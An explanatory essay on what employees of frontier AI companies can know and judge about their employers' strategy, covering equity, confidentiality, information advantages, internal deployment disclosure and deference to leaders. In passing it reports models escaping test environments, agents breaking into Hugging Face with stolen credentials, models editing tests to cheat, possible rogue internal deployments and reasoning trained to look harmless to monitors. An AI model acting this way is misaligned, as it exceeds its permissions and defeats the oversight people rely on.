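# How well employees of AI companies can judge their company's strategy, and what that means for outside oversight

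## Who the insiders are and what they are asked to judge

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Each company's strategy consists of its large decisions about how fast to build, what to release, whom to take money from, which laws to support and when to stop. Outsiders see the results of these decisions but seldom the reasoning, so journalists, legislators and friends of the staff often ask employees whether the company is behaving well. The quality of the answer depends a lot on what exactly they ask about, because an employee can have excellent evidence on one part of the question and almost none on another.

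The question became prominent in September and October 2026. Over the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic had each announced that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems. More than 1,300 employees of frontier companies had signed a July letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). Then Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned with a public warning that reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (MPR News, 2026). Within a month, OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public at the time.

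### The companies and their staff

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes foundation models as general-purpose technologies that take a great deal of data and computing power to produce and can be used in many different applications. Frontier models are the most capable foundation models. California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a foundation model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A "large" frontier developer also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, including its affiliates' revenue.

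"Insider" here means a current employee below the top leadership. Anthropic alone had around 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO*. Insiders do very different jobs. Capability researchers make models stronger, for instance by devising training methods and running them on huge clusters of chips. Safety researchers study whether models do what their developers intend, and build the tests, monitors and safeguards meant to catch them when they don't. The line between capability and safety research is blurry, since a better training method can make a model both more useful and better behaved. Policy staff deal with governments and draft the company's positions on legislation. Product staff turn models into things that customers pay for.

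The technical staff have more bargaining power than most employees. *Researchers United*, an early 2025 Brookings commentary by a venture capitalist, repeats one technologist's guess that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model, and argues that losing such people could be fatal to a lab. Technical staff have at various times resisted military contracts, demanded better whistleblower protection and forced a board to take back a chief executive it had fired. But the commentary also acknowledges that probably no single employee can stop a release, because training a model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more and the leaders control the budget.

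Above the insiders sit the leaders, meaning the chief executive, the founders and other top executives, and above them a board of directors that can in principle replace the chief executive. Who controls the board varies. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed before selling shares to the public, sets out an unusual arrangement:

- The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees who are supposed to have no financial stake in the company, generally elects and removes a majority of the directors.
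- The seven founders hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally.
- Other employees receive a class of stock that carries a vote only on certain limited matters.

The limited vote may matter more than it sounds. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees, acting together, to overrule the Trust. If that reading is right, Anthropic's employees are one of the checks on its strategy as well as a source of opinion about it. Day to day, though, employees at Anthropic and other AI companies carry out a strategy that others have chosen.

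### Equity, secrecy and outside checks

Much of what staff earn comes as equity (shares or rights to shares). Equity vests when it becomes the employee's own, and employees who leave before then usually forfeit it. The standard schedule is four years with a one-year "cliff", according to Walker's *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees*. Employees get nothing if they leave before the first year is up, a quarter of the equity once they complete it, and the rest in instalments. OpenAI cut its cliff to six months in 2025 and then told staff it was abolishing it. An executive said the change was meant to encourage new employees to take risks, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025). The later instalments still depend on staying.

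Anthropic employees have large sums that depend on staying at the company. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) counted about 1.03 billion shares tied to stock units that had not yet met their service condition when the company went public. At the offer price of $83, those shares were worth roughly $85 billion, which holders would receive only if they kept working there. The prospectus gives no breakdown by person, so an average would be a poor guide to any particular researcher's stake.

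Staff also owe their employer confidentiality. Contracts and internal rules typically forbid them to share trade secrets, unreleased results or internal discussions except through approved channels. OpenAI said the three dismissals were for breaking such rules, in a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. The law limits these duties. SB 53, for example, bars a frontier developer from using a contract to stop certain safety staff from telling the authorities about a catastrophic danger. But an insider who talks to an outsider about work usually has to leave things out, and the outsider can't tell how much.

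A safety framework is a company's published policy on which risks it tracks and what it will do when a model becomes dangerous. California requires large frontier developers to publish one and comply with it. The framework must describe, among other things, how the company sets danger thresholds, reviews its safeguards before a release and uses outside assessors. If the company materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Staff and outsiders can therefore compare the company's actions with the same document.

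Third-party evaluators are outside organisations that test a company's models or examine its safety work. METR, a nonprofit, is one of the best known. After OpenAI's agents used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI brought in METR, which published a detailed report in late August 2026, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). These evaluators depend on the company for access and on its staff for explanations, so they are less separate from the insiders than the term "third-party" suggests.

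### Facts, conduct and strategy

"Is the company acting responsibly?" can be a question about at least three different things.

Insiders may be asked to judge a technical fact, such as whether a model cheats on tests. Before anyone can check that claim, it has to specify which tests, how often, and against what instructions. Suppose a team gives a model 1,000 programming tasks in which it could edit the test instead of fixing the program. The team can count the runs in which the model edits the test, and another team with access to the model can repeat the count. People may disagree about whether the tasks are realistic or what the result implies for later models, but they know roughly what further evidence would change their minds. A researcher who ran the experiment is about as well placed as anyone to judge such a claim.

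Insiders may also be asked to judge conduct, for example whether the company skipped a test it had promised to run. A lawyer could settle this by comparing the promise in the safety framework with the test logs and the release date, without any opinion on where AI is heading. Under AGORA's text of California's SB 53, a large frontier developer that fails to comply with its own framework, or makes a materially false statement about complying, faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Some questions about conduct are harder to settle from records. Records can show whether a company reviewed its safeguards before release, but whether the safeguards were adequate is partly a technical question and partly a matter of how much risk one will accept.

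Insiders may also be asked to judge strategy, such as the claim that building faster is better than letting a rival lead. According to Nolan, Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, has written that companies keep building partly because of commercial pressure and partly because they fear "less responsible" competitors. It helps to write that fear out as an argument.

Suppose a company is deciding whether to speed up. Let *c* be the chance of a catastrophe if it leads the field and *d* the chance if a rival leads. Speeding up raises its chance of leading by *q*, but the hurry also leaves less time for safety work and so adds *r* to the danger whoever leads. Then speeding up lowers the total risk only if

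q × (d − c) > r.

In an invented example, speeding up makes the company 20 percentage points more likely to lead, and the rival is 10 points more dangerous. Speeding up then avoids 2 points of danger, so the argument for racing succeeds if the hurry adds 1 point of danger but fails if it adds 3.

A safety researcher may have useful evidence about *c* and *r*, because they depend on how well the company's methods work and how much those methods would improve with more time. But *d* depends on how a competitor trains and guards models that the researcher has probably never seen, and *q* depends on how the competitor reacts. If the competitor speeds up, the company may gain no lead while the danger rises for everyone.

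Judging a company's strategy also takes political judgment, because companies could slow down together instead of racing or slowing down alone. Mowshowitz takes Anthropic's filing to mean that the company will accept outside evaluators working inside it but will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does too. Whether that is wise depends on whether governments or competitors could be persuaded to agree, and company leaders disagree widely about this. *As AI CEOs clash over regulation, a new culture war is brewing* (Nolan, 2026) describes them as split over who should regulate advanced AI. According to an account quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeated a call for slower development at a conference that September, while the head of the chip maker Nvidia urged developers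 to "run as fast as you can". No one can tell from how a model behaves in testing whether a treaty or a law would hold.

The judgment also depends on values, and the inequality leaves out most of them because it counts only catastrophes. Someone who expects AI to cure diseases will also want to count the people who die while a slower company waits. Someone else may think that no private company is entitled to impose a serious risk of death on people who never agreed to it, even when the company's arithmetic supports doing so. These two people could accept every number above and still disagree about what the company should do.

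Some evidence suggests that people with access to the same technology still disagree about strategy. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen people familiar with debates over the two companies' strongest unreleased models. Many employees doubted that anyone could release these models safely. Some believed researchers could fix the control problem, while others wanted companies to stop training new models entirely. Another dispute was over whether to keep frontier models for internal use, and an Anthropic spokesperson replied that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe." The sources chose to speak to a reporter, so their views can't show how opinion divides among the staff. They also came from inside and outside two companies and may not have had the same facts. Still, more complete test results seem unlikely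 to have made them all agree on one policy.

### Knowing more, judging better and having to act

People often reason that an insider "works there, so she would know, and if it were bad she would have left." This depends on three separate claims: that she knows more than outsiders, that she judges the company better because of it, and that a bad verdict would oblige her to act.

The first claim is often true, at least about the insider's own part of the company, but the second doesn't follow from it. In *How useful is the information you get*, on the blog of the AI safety group Redwood Research, Buck observes that the success of ChatGPT seems to have surprised everyone, including people who had worked on it. They knew the product better than anyone and still misjudged how the public would receive it. Buck also reports that some company employees moderately changed their views of the danger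 after learning how their employer trains models, while others found that the private information made less difference. More access also doesn't always lead to a firm judgment. In September 2026 Aidan Clark, OpenAI's vice president of research, wondered in a public post whether things were moving too fast and admitted to being "honestly not sure", as quoted in Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026).

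The Brookings commentary makes a reasonable case for the other side, arguing that technical staff are closest to the technology, know which fixes would help and which would backfire, and have less ego at stake than their leaders in changing their minds. The point about fixes is persuasive because engineers can try fixes and see whether they fail. It gives much less reason to trust them on how a foreign competitor will respond to a pause, which a diplomat or a historian of arms races might judge better, even with no inside information.

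Whether an insider has a duty to speak is a separate question. An office assistant who sees a manager delete a failed test result may have a strong reason to report it, even with no special judgement about AI. A researcher with a brilliant critique of the company's strategy, drawn from public documents, may have no more duty to publish it than any other well-read citizen. SB 53 partly reflects this separation. It protects safety staff who report a violation, or a specific and substantial danger, but does not require them to report. To be protected, they need only "reasonable cause to believe", not proof or a worked-out view on whether the company should be racing.

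### An invented case

Ruth, a hypothetical safety researcher, has worked at a frontier AI company for three years. When she joined, the company granted her 40,000 shares on the standard four-year vesting schedule. She now owns 30,000, and the other 10,000 will vest over the coming year if she stays. At $80 a share, she would give up $800,000 by leaving today, and the value of the $2.4 million in shares she already owns depends on how well the company does. She has signed a confidentiality agreement. She likes her colleagues, and she took the job because she thought the work might prevent a disaster.

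Over dinner a friend who teaches at a school asks her whether the company is acting responsibly.

Ruth designed the tests that showed the newest model cheating, and she could defend those results to any expert. A colleague has told her that the company released the model without running an evaluation its safety framework promised, but she hasn't seen the log, and there may have been a later test she doesn't know about. The leaders have explained at staff meetings that the company should build such models this quickly because a slower pace would give the lead to a more reckless rival. She finds this plausible on most days, but she has never seen the rival's unreleased models or its safety tests, and she doesn't know what the leaders have seen.

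## What employees can see and what they cannot

An employee's information advantage is what she knows about the company that a well-informed outsider does not. The number of secrets she knows is a poor measure of this advantage, because she may know a thousand confidential facts about office leases and server contracts and still be no better able than the outsider to judge whether the company is careful.

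### An estimate of 2.5 months

In May 2026 Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research proposed a way to measure inside knowledge by its usefulness. An outside researcher chooses between the private information that normally comes with a job at a frontier AI company and a crystal ball that shows everything they would learn over the next *n* months by staying outside, including rumours. The information advantage is the value of *n* at which the researcher would consider the two equally useful for making AI go well. Shlegeris's answer for himself was 2.5 months.

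The 2.5-month figure compares the value of two different sets of knowledge, what an employee knows now and what the crystal ball would show. Some inside knowledge never becomes public, so outsiders don't learn everything that insiders know 2.5 months later. The crystal ball would also show some things the employee doesn't know, such as a rival's next model.

The estimate rests on Buck's own judgement and some informal conversations. He says he isn't very sure of it, though the company employees he asked gave a similar median answer, and he would like someone to run a proper survey. He is also unusually well informed, since he talks to researchers at frontier companies all the time and hears the industry's gossip. For a schoolteacher, a job at the company would be worth many more months, but she could get much of that extra knowledge from a well-connected outsider, who might have less at stake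 in the answer.

Buck deliberately excludes from the measure other benefits of working at a company, such as using the newest models to speed up one's own research. The measure also doesn't reflect that an employee who sees an odd result can often change the experiment and run it again, which is a better way to learn than reading the report early.

Buck also guesses that a technical employee closes more than half of the information gap between a researcher like him and the company's chief executive. If usefulness added up evenly, the chief executive's advantage over the employee would then be worth less than five months. But the remaining gap may matter more for strategy than its size suggests, because engineers learn about training methods and test results through their work, while a few executives usually handle the talks with investors and governments. An employee might close 90% of the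 gap on how the models behave but only 10% of the gap on why the company decided to speed up.

### Safety work, capabilities and algorithms

Buck thinks the information advantage matters most for safety work. Insiders know much more about how the company trains its current models to behave, which problems come up and what the staff do about them. For example, the public knows very little about how frontier companies do character training, which is meant to give a model a stable personality and values. Companies also make models more capable through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. How a company combines the two could affect whether a model learns to scheme, meaning to pursue hidden goals while appearing cooperative. The details would help researchers estimate that danger, but mostly only employees know them.

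Insiders also see how their colleagues react to bad news. Suppose a test suggests, a week before launch, that a new model deceives its users. The public may eventually read a paragraph about the result in the model's documentation, but employees who were in the meeting about it know whether the executive in charge asked for more tests or asked who had designed this one. Buck considers this knowledge valuable and notes that it isn't really secret, only hard to judge from outside. It is also hard to apply what someone learns this way about one company to another.

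Employees' knowledge of their leaders helps them judge the company's strategy, because a plan to build fast and stop at the first serious danger works only if the leaders would actually stop. But most employees have only seen their leaders handle smaller problems, such as a two-week launch delay. They have to predict from that whether the same leaders would give up a product worth billions, and they could easily be wrong.

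Model capabilities come second in Buck's ranking. OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text, about seven months before releasing it. During those months, staff with access knew that a much more intelligent model was coming. OpenAI also kept o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, secret for about ten months. The work existed under the name Q* by November 2023, and OpenAI released o1 in September 2024.

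Those leads are much longer than 2.5 months, but they are the best examples, and each concerns a single model. Buck thought that competition had mostly removed such leads by the time of his estimate, because companies were releasing models soon after training and testing them. Even when Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the general public, it published evaluation results one month after starting to use it internally.

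Buck ranks algorithms last. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, aren't far behind closed ones even though their makers have less computing power and worse data, so the closed companies' secret methods probably don't add much. Buck concedes that open-weight developers probably trained partly on the outputs of closed models, which makes their methods look better than they are. He also argues that most algorithmic secrets have little to do with safety. In his view, none of the publicly known changes to model architecture since the first GPT matter much for understanding whether models will do what people intend. An employee who knows the company's best training trick may be no better than an outsider at judging whether the company is safe.

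There have been exceptions. Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI knew the "Chinchilla" scaling laws, which describe how best to divide a training budget between a larger model and more data, before Google DeepMind published them. Outsiders could have used these laws to predict AI progress. OpenAI staff also seem to have learned early that scaling up reinforcement learning on multi-step tasks would not by itself produce enormous gains.

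Buck still wishes he knew how companies train their reasoning models. Developers read a model's written reasoning to catch bad intentions. If training rewards final answers that look good, the model may also learn to write reasoning that looks harmless whatever it is doing. The people who run the training can measure how strong this effect is, while outsiders have to guess.

### Compartments, rivals and surprises

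Companies can limit what employees see through compartmentalisation, which means restricting information to the staff who need it. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that OpenAI uses a system called "tenting", in which only people admitted to a project can see information about it. For example, *OpenAI is ramping up security*, a Decoder article drawing on the Financial Times, says that staff working on o1 could discuss it only with colleagues who also had access.

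The ten-month lead on o1 is one of the longest that insiders have had over the public, but only employees with access to the project had it. An OpenAI employee on another team may have learned little more about o1 than a well-connected outsider who heard the rumours. If such an employee says she has seen nothing alarming, the weight of that statement depends on which projects she can see.

OpenAI understandably tightened its rules, because it suspected the Chinese company DeepSeek of using ChatGPT's output to train a competing model, and a stolen frontier model could be used to do harm. But rules that protect a model from theft also make employees less reliable sources on what the company is doing.

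Employees also have to wait for news about other companies like everyone else, though some companies track rumours about their competitors well, and Buck reports getting "great gossip" about one company from friends at another. Employees can learn from gossip that a rival has a strong new model, but they are much less likely to learn how well its safeguards work. They would need to know that to argue that racing is safer than letting the rival lead.

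Here an outsider with the right access can know more than any employee. The evaluator METR examined AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), its staff had access to the most capable internal models at all four companies and to non-public information about how the companies used them. METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without human knowledge. Ruth might have reached the same view about her own employer, but she couldn't have compared four companies.

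Insiders can also be wrong about things close to their own work, as ChatGPT's makers were about its reception. DeepSeek's v3 model was much better than most people expected, including employees of American AI companies. In November 2026, Mills reported that recent breakthroughs at OpenAI and Anthropic had shocked researchers. People who work with a model every day quickly learn what it can do, but they have a much weaker basis for predicting what the next one will do. A team that is proud of its own methods may also pay too little attention to progress elsewhere.

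### Models that stay inside

Buck expected the information advantage to shrink for a while and then perhaps to grow a great deal. Both changes depend on how much competition a company faces. A company in a close race can't keep its best model to itself for seven months without losing customers to a rival. But if one company's models became good enough to speed up its own research, that company would pull ahead, feel less pressure to release anything, and be able to use its best systems to build better ones.

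*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) described this incentive a year earlier. AI researchers are the scarcest and most valuable labour in an AI company, so a system that can do their work may be worth more to the company used internally than sold. A company that is ahead can then get further ahead. Stix and colleagues thought companies might use some of their most advanced systems only internally, possibly for as long as those systems were in service.

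By November 2026, part of this had happened. Mills's sources said that Anthropic and OpenAI both had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. An Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The companies were holding models back because they were struggling to make them safe enough to release. This differs from the reason Stix and colleagues had emphasised, but the effect on outsiders is much the same. Buck's estimate of 2.5 months assumed fairly quick releases, so it is probably too low for an employee who was using those models in late 2026.

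Outsiders may also learn less from the models that companies do release. A company can sell a finished product, such as a research assistant or a coding agent, that gives customers results but shows them little of how the underlying model works. A month's delay also matters more when progress is fast. If models improve as much in two months as they once did in a year, an outsider who is two months behind may be commenting on safety decisions that nobody can reverse.

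The average employee won't necessarily know more as the gap between what an AI company knows and what the public knows grows. Stix and colleagues recommend that companies limit who can use their most advanced internal systems, with tiers of access based on need and perhaps security clearances. This would make theft and misuse harder, but fewer employees would have worked with the strongest model. Most of the staff could therefore know little more about it than the public does, even as the company's lead over the public grew.

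### Disclosing internal use

One remedy is to make companies report on how they use their own models. Existing law partly requires this. Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, found no broad duty in American law to tell the public about dangerous model behaviour or alarming new capabilities. But California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and New York's RAISE Act requires similar confidential summaries. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that the EU's AI Act may cover models that a company never releases.

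Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, point out that SB 53 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI don't specify what information about internal use a company has to give. They propose questions about the models' capabilities, their uses, the safeguards on them and the rules for staff. If companies can't answer everything, Charnock and colleagues would start with four:

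- Which worrying behaviours does the company watch for, and what will it do if it sees them?
- How do the internal models' abilities differ from those of public models in areas such as hacking?
- What safeguards apply to the internal models?
- What share of changes to the process for training frontier models does a human expert review, and how?

Suppose a company answered the last question by reporting that experts reviewed 80% of such changes in January and 15% in June. Readers would learn that AI systems were building their successors with little human checking, and the company would reveal almost nothing about its training method to competitors.

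Charnock and colleagues want companies to report whenever their internal use changes significantly, and at least every 90 days. The public would get a summary, and regulators and trusted evaluators would get the sensitive details. A proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation has a similar aim. It would give the federal government a closer look at how companies use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*).

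There are reasonable objections to public disclosure. A company that reveals it has moved much of its computing power to internal research may prompt its rivals to do the same. A company that has to publish its failures may also look for them less carefully. Charnock and colleagues think confidential reporting can deal with most such problems, and they may be right about trade secrets. Verification seems harder, because a company could understate the danger if nobody outside can inspect the models. Charnock and colleagues reply that companies have only weak incentives to mislead, since a written report can later be used against them. But that requires someone to find out that the report was false, and employees with access to the models are among the few people who could.

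### Evidence from ordinary firms

Researchers have tested employees' knowledge of their firms far more thoroughly in other industries than in AI. Much of the evidence comes from Glassdoor, a website where employees anonymously rate their employers and say whether they expect business to get better, stay the same or get worse over the next six months.

Huang, Li and Markov (2018), in *What Do Employees Know?*, later published in *The Accounting Review*, found that these predictions help to forecast a company's operating performance, even after taking account of past results. The average prediction forecast performance better when it came from a larger, more diverse and more knowledgeable group of employees, and it predicted bad news more strongly than good news. According to FIU Business' *Are Online Employee Posts Solid Performance Indicators?*, full-time and longer-serving staff were more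 informative than part-time and newer staff.

*A new era of voluntary disclosure?* (Hales, Moon and Swenson, 2018) used 158,352 employee reviews of 1,265 large American companies. Later sales and profits tended to be higher when employees were more optimistic, and companies reported larger write-downs and restructuring charges when employees were gloomier. The reviews also helped predict earnings surprises, the difference between a company's results and what financial analysts expected, so the employees knew something the analysts didn't.

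Employees' opinions might have predicted results simply because people at well-run companies are cheerful. To check this, Hales and colleagues looked at former employees, who would share the general impression of the company but have older information. Former employees' opinions predicted results less well. The opinions of people with more than three years at the company usually predicted better than those of newer staff. Both patterns suggest that the opinions reflect specific knowledge that goes out of date. They give the example of a clerk who handles unpaid invoices and notices that customers are paying later, before this shows up in the accounts. Still, ratings are a noisy measure. CFA Institute (2020), summarising a study of more than a million Glassdoor reviews, cautions that employees mostly rate their own satisfaction and that the economic environment may influence their ratings.

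Do the leaders already know what their employees know? Huang, Li and Markov (2019), in *The Information Asymmetry between Top Management and Rank-and-File Employees*, tried to find out by comparing 91,978 employee predictions with 11,686 earnings forecasts by managers at 994 firms. Their reasoning starts from a simple model in which earnings depend on many separate and equally important pieces of news. Let *E* be the number of pieces that only employees know and *C* the number that employees and managers both know. Then the share of the employees' knowledge that managers lack is

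E / (E + C).

If employees know ten pieces of news and managers know seven of those ten, the share of employees' news that managers lack is 0.3. The managers' forecasts will be wrong because of the news they missed. So if employees' expectations predict the managers' errors, employees must know something that didn't get into the forecasts. In the model, the slope from regressing managers' errors on employees' forecasts equals the share of news that managers lack. Glassdoor has a three-point rating instead of a dollar forecast, so the measured slope doesn't equal that share, but a positive slope is still evidence that managers lack information.

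A rise of one standard deviation in employee optimism went with a rise of 0.05 percentage points in the managers' forecast error, about half the size of the average error. The managers' personal share trades didn't reflect what employees knew either, even though the managers could have profited from it. This suggests that chief executives miss things their staff know, rather than choosing to leave them out of forecasts. VoxChina's *Do CEOs Know Best?* describes a study of Chinese firms in which chief executives tended to appraise their firms more accurately than managers or workers did. The two results are compatible, since the best-informed person in a firm can still lack something that thousands of others know between them.

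The evidence from investment decisions is more mixed. Shlomo Benartzi's 2001 study of American retirement accounts found that employees put about 40% of their discretionary contributions into company stock at firms whose shares had done best over the previous ten years, compared with about 10% at firms whose shares had done worst. These choices did not predict how the shares did afterwards. The employees seem to have expected past success to continue. *Employees' Investment Decisions About Company Stock* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2004), which used data on 94,191 participants in company retirement plans, likewise found that high past returns influenced how much people invested.

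Babenko and Sen (2016), in *Do Nonexecutive Employees Have Valuable Information?*, found the opposite in plans through which lower-level employees buy their company's shares. The quarter of firms where employees bought most outperformed the quarter where they bought least by 10% over the following year. *Information Dispersion across Employees and Stock Returns* reports that even the arrivals and departures of ordinary staff help to predict share returns. The difference may arise because many people set their retirement contributions once and forget about them, while buying shares or changing jobs makes them think about the company's prospects. Benartzi's result is still a useful warning that employees can have real information and yet base an important decision on how well the company has done so far.

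The warning applies to AI companies, whose staff have watched their models improve and their share values rise for years. A strategy of racing could produce excellent sales every year until it produced a catastrophe, and the sales would be little guide to how close the catastrophe was. An employee could still easily treat the company's record of success as evidence that its strategy is wise.

The positive findings are also narrow. These studies mostly score employees on sales, earnings or share prices, whose outcomes are known within about a year. Much of the employees' knowledge comes from their daily work, and the researchers usually average over many people. The findings are good evidence that staff as a group notice when a product is failing or a project is late, and perhaps when safety work is falling behind, but not that they can tell whether a rival would be more reckless or whether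 a treaty would hold. Nobody has a record of thousands of predictions of that second kind and their outcomes.

### What Ruth knows

Ruth can speak with confidence about the cheating tests. She also knows what her manager did when she reported the results, and after three years she has a fair idea of which promises to her team the company tends to keep. She can judge better than almost any outsider whether the safety staff have enough time to do their work.

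The employee knows only some of the facts about the evaluation that her colleague says the company skipped, because another team keeps the logs and she may not have permission to read them. She can see that the model cheats and make an informed guess about what in its training caused this, but the people who designed the rewards could tell her whether she is right. She has heard how the chief executive talks about danger at staff meetings, but not with investors.

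She knows roughly as much about the rival as a well-connected outsider does, plus some gossip from a former colleague who moved there. She has no inside information on whether the rival would slow down if her company did, and the rival's leaders may not have decided themselves. She also can't learn from her work whether governments could make both companies stop.

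## Whether employees should defer to leaders on strategy

Ruth finds the leaders' case for building fast plausible, but she can't check the part about the rival. It would be natural for her to defer to the leaders on that question, which means accepting their judgement without checking their reasons because she thinks they know more. Deferring is different from following instructions. Ruth can run the tests her manager asks for and still tell her friend that she doesn't know whether the company should be racing. If she deferred, she would say that the strategy is probably right because the leaders chose it.

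The argument for deferring goes roughly like this:

1. The leaders see more of the company's situation than the employee does.
2. Judging the strategy takes the information that they see.
3. The leaders want the same things as the employee.
4. So the employee should trust their choice.

Even if the first three claims are true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow, because well-informed people with good aims can still reason badly. The argument also depends on the leaders being good at this kind of judgement. A patient can reasonably defer to a surgeon who has done an operation 500 times at a hospital that records deaths, but no chief executive has a similar record of deciding whether to race towards superhuman AI.

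The claim that leaders see more is mostly true, although the Glassdoor research suggests they also miss things their staff know. The other two claims are much more doubtful.

### Whether judging strategy takes secret information

Some strategic decisions do depend on things that only leaders know. Whether to accept an investment, for example, may depend on what the investor asked for in private and how soon the company would otherwise run out of money. Ruth couldn't work out either of these from public documents.

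Employees often have less reason to defer to leaders about which laws to support. In 2025 Jack Clark, Anthropic's head of policy, publicly criticised New York's RAISE Act, warning that its fines were a real risk to smaller companies. The bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, replied that it covered only companies spending more than $100 million on computing power for their final training runs. One could defend Clark by taking "smaller" to mean "smaller than Google", but any employee who read the bill could have judged the dispute about as well as the chief executive.

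Employees may still defer on such questions because they feel they lack the expertise. In *Neel Nanda's Shortform*, a 2024 discussion on LessWrong (an online forum popular with AI safety researchers), someone asked Nanda how much he had known about Anthropic's policy work. He had worked there for six months before leaving in mid-2022. He said he had heard "various bits of gossip", both as an employee and afterwards, but wasn't confident that he understood any of it. He was somewhat sad that Anthropic's leaders had, as he understood them, said it was too early to regulate AI. He was also surprised, because he thought they expected powerful AI fairly soon. But he wasn't confident in this reaction either, because policy was "not at all my area of expertise".

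Another participant in the thread replied that this position was reasonable for any one technical researcher but left "pretty little accountability" when many took it. People had once expected Anthropic's technical staff to quit or blow the whistle if the company seriously betrayed its aims. But if the company were quietly working to weaken regulation, many researchers wouldn't know. Others might get a bad impression and then remind themselves that policy is complicated and they aren't policy people.

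In that situation, the only insiders who feel qualified to judge the company's policy work are the people doing it. Almost nobody may be checking what the company tells legislators, even if it has thousands of conscientious employees.

The thread is weaker evidence about whether Anthropic's policy work was bad. One comment reported that a surprising number of people at good policy organisations thought it mostly unhelpful, but this is hearsay. The same comment complained that Anthropic had opposed every AI regulation proposal so far. Nanda guessed that Anthropic would push for more policies he supported than any other lab would. Later events partly support his guess. Amodei wrote in 2026 that Anthropic had supported state laws including SB 53 in California, RAISE in New York and SB 315 in Illinois. But a company can have a decent policy record even if its technical staff checked nothing,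 so the problem of accountability remains.

The participant who raised that problem saw no easy solution but thought technical staff could at least ask leaders to explain their positions more. Asking takes less expertise than writing a policy. Ruth can ask why the company's description of a bill doesn't match the bill's text without knowing how to draft a liability law.

### Whether leaders want what employees want

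Anthropic's staff have had reasons to think that their leaders share their aims. *My understanding of Anthropic strategy*, written before the company published its own account in March 2023, reports interviews with staff by someone considering a job there. The staff pointed out that the founders had led safety and policy work at OpenAI, that few of them had left Anthropic, and that the company screened new hires for concern about AI's risks. They also said that anyone could question a planned release or publication and that colleagues took such doubts seriously.

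One commenter argued that Amodei's history showed a commitment to capabilities as well as to safety, because he had led OpenAI's safety team only until 2018 and had then directed its research while it built GPT-2 and GPT-3. Another asked whether taking doubts seriously meant that they could change the strategy, or only that someone would listen politely. The interviewer had the impression that the team had sometimes delayed a decision until it had dealt with a doubt, but found it hard to tell whether it then decided differently or just later. The interviewer thought Anthropic might change its whole direction if staff made a credible case against advancing capabilities, but nobody had yet tested this.

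Shared aims are also not enough. Suppose that Ruth and her chief executive both want above all to avoid a catastrophe. In the earlier invented example, speeding up avoided 2 percentage points of risk by making a reckless rival less likely to lead. If the chief executive thinks speeding up also adds 1 point of risk and Ruth thinks it adds 3, they should reach opposite conclusions about racing, even though neither is selfish or dishonest. One critic of Anthropic has made this complaint about its leaders, arguing that they worry much less than the critic does about AI systems turning out badly misaligned, and so would be more likely to keep building stronger models when the evidence is ambiguous. As the critic says, this has nothing to do with whether the leaders are honest.

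### The case that Anthropic is untrustworthy

That complaint came up in a long argument about whether staff should trust Anthropic's leaders at all. In November 2025 Mikhail Samin published "Unless its governance changes, Anthropic is untrustworthy" on LessWrong. Samin wanted employees and applicants to ask whether the leaders were what they presented themselves as. The main charges were these:

- **Advancing the frontier.** Two early investors, Dustin Moskovitz and Nishad Singh, came away from talking to Amodei believing that Anthropic had committed not to push the frontier of AI capabilities. In March 2024 it released Claude 3 Opus, which by its own account outperformed its peers on most common tests.
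- **Weakening the safety framework.** In October 2023 Anthropic promised to manage its plans and finances so that it could pause training if necessary. A later version dropped the promise, and the list of changes didn't mention it. Anthropic had also promised to define the tests for each new level of danger before training models at the level below. It removed this promise in October 2024 and acknowledged the change only in a later version.
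- **Lobbying against oversight.** In 2023 Amodei told the US Senate that the law should require testing and audits of AI models. The next year Anthropic opposed parts of SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor eventually vetoed, including penalties for inadequate safety plans before any harm had occurred.
- **Silencing former staff.** Some severance agreements forbade people to criticise the company or to reveal that the agreement existed. Anthropic began removing such terms in 2024, and a co-founder expressed regret that some agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could mention them.

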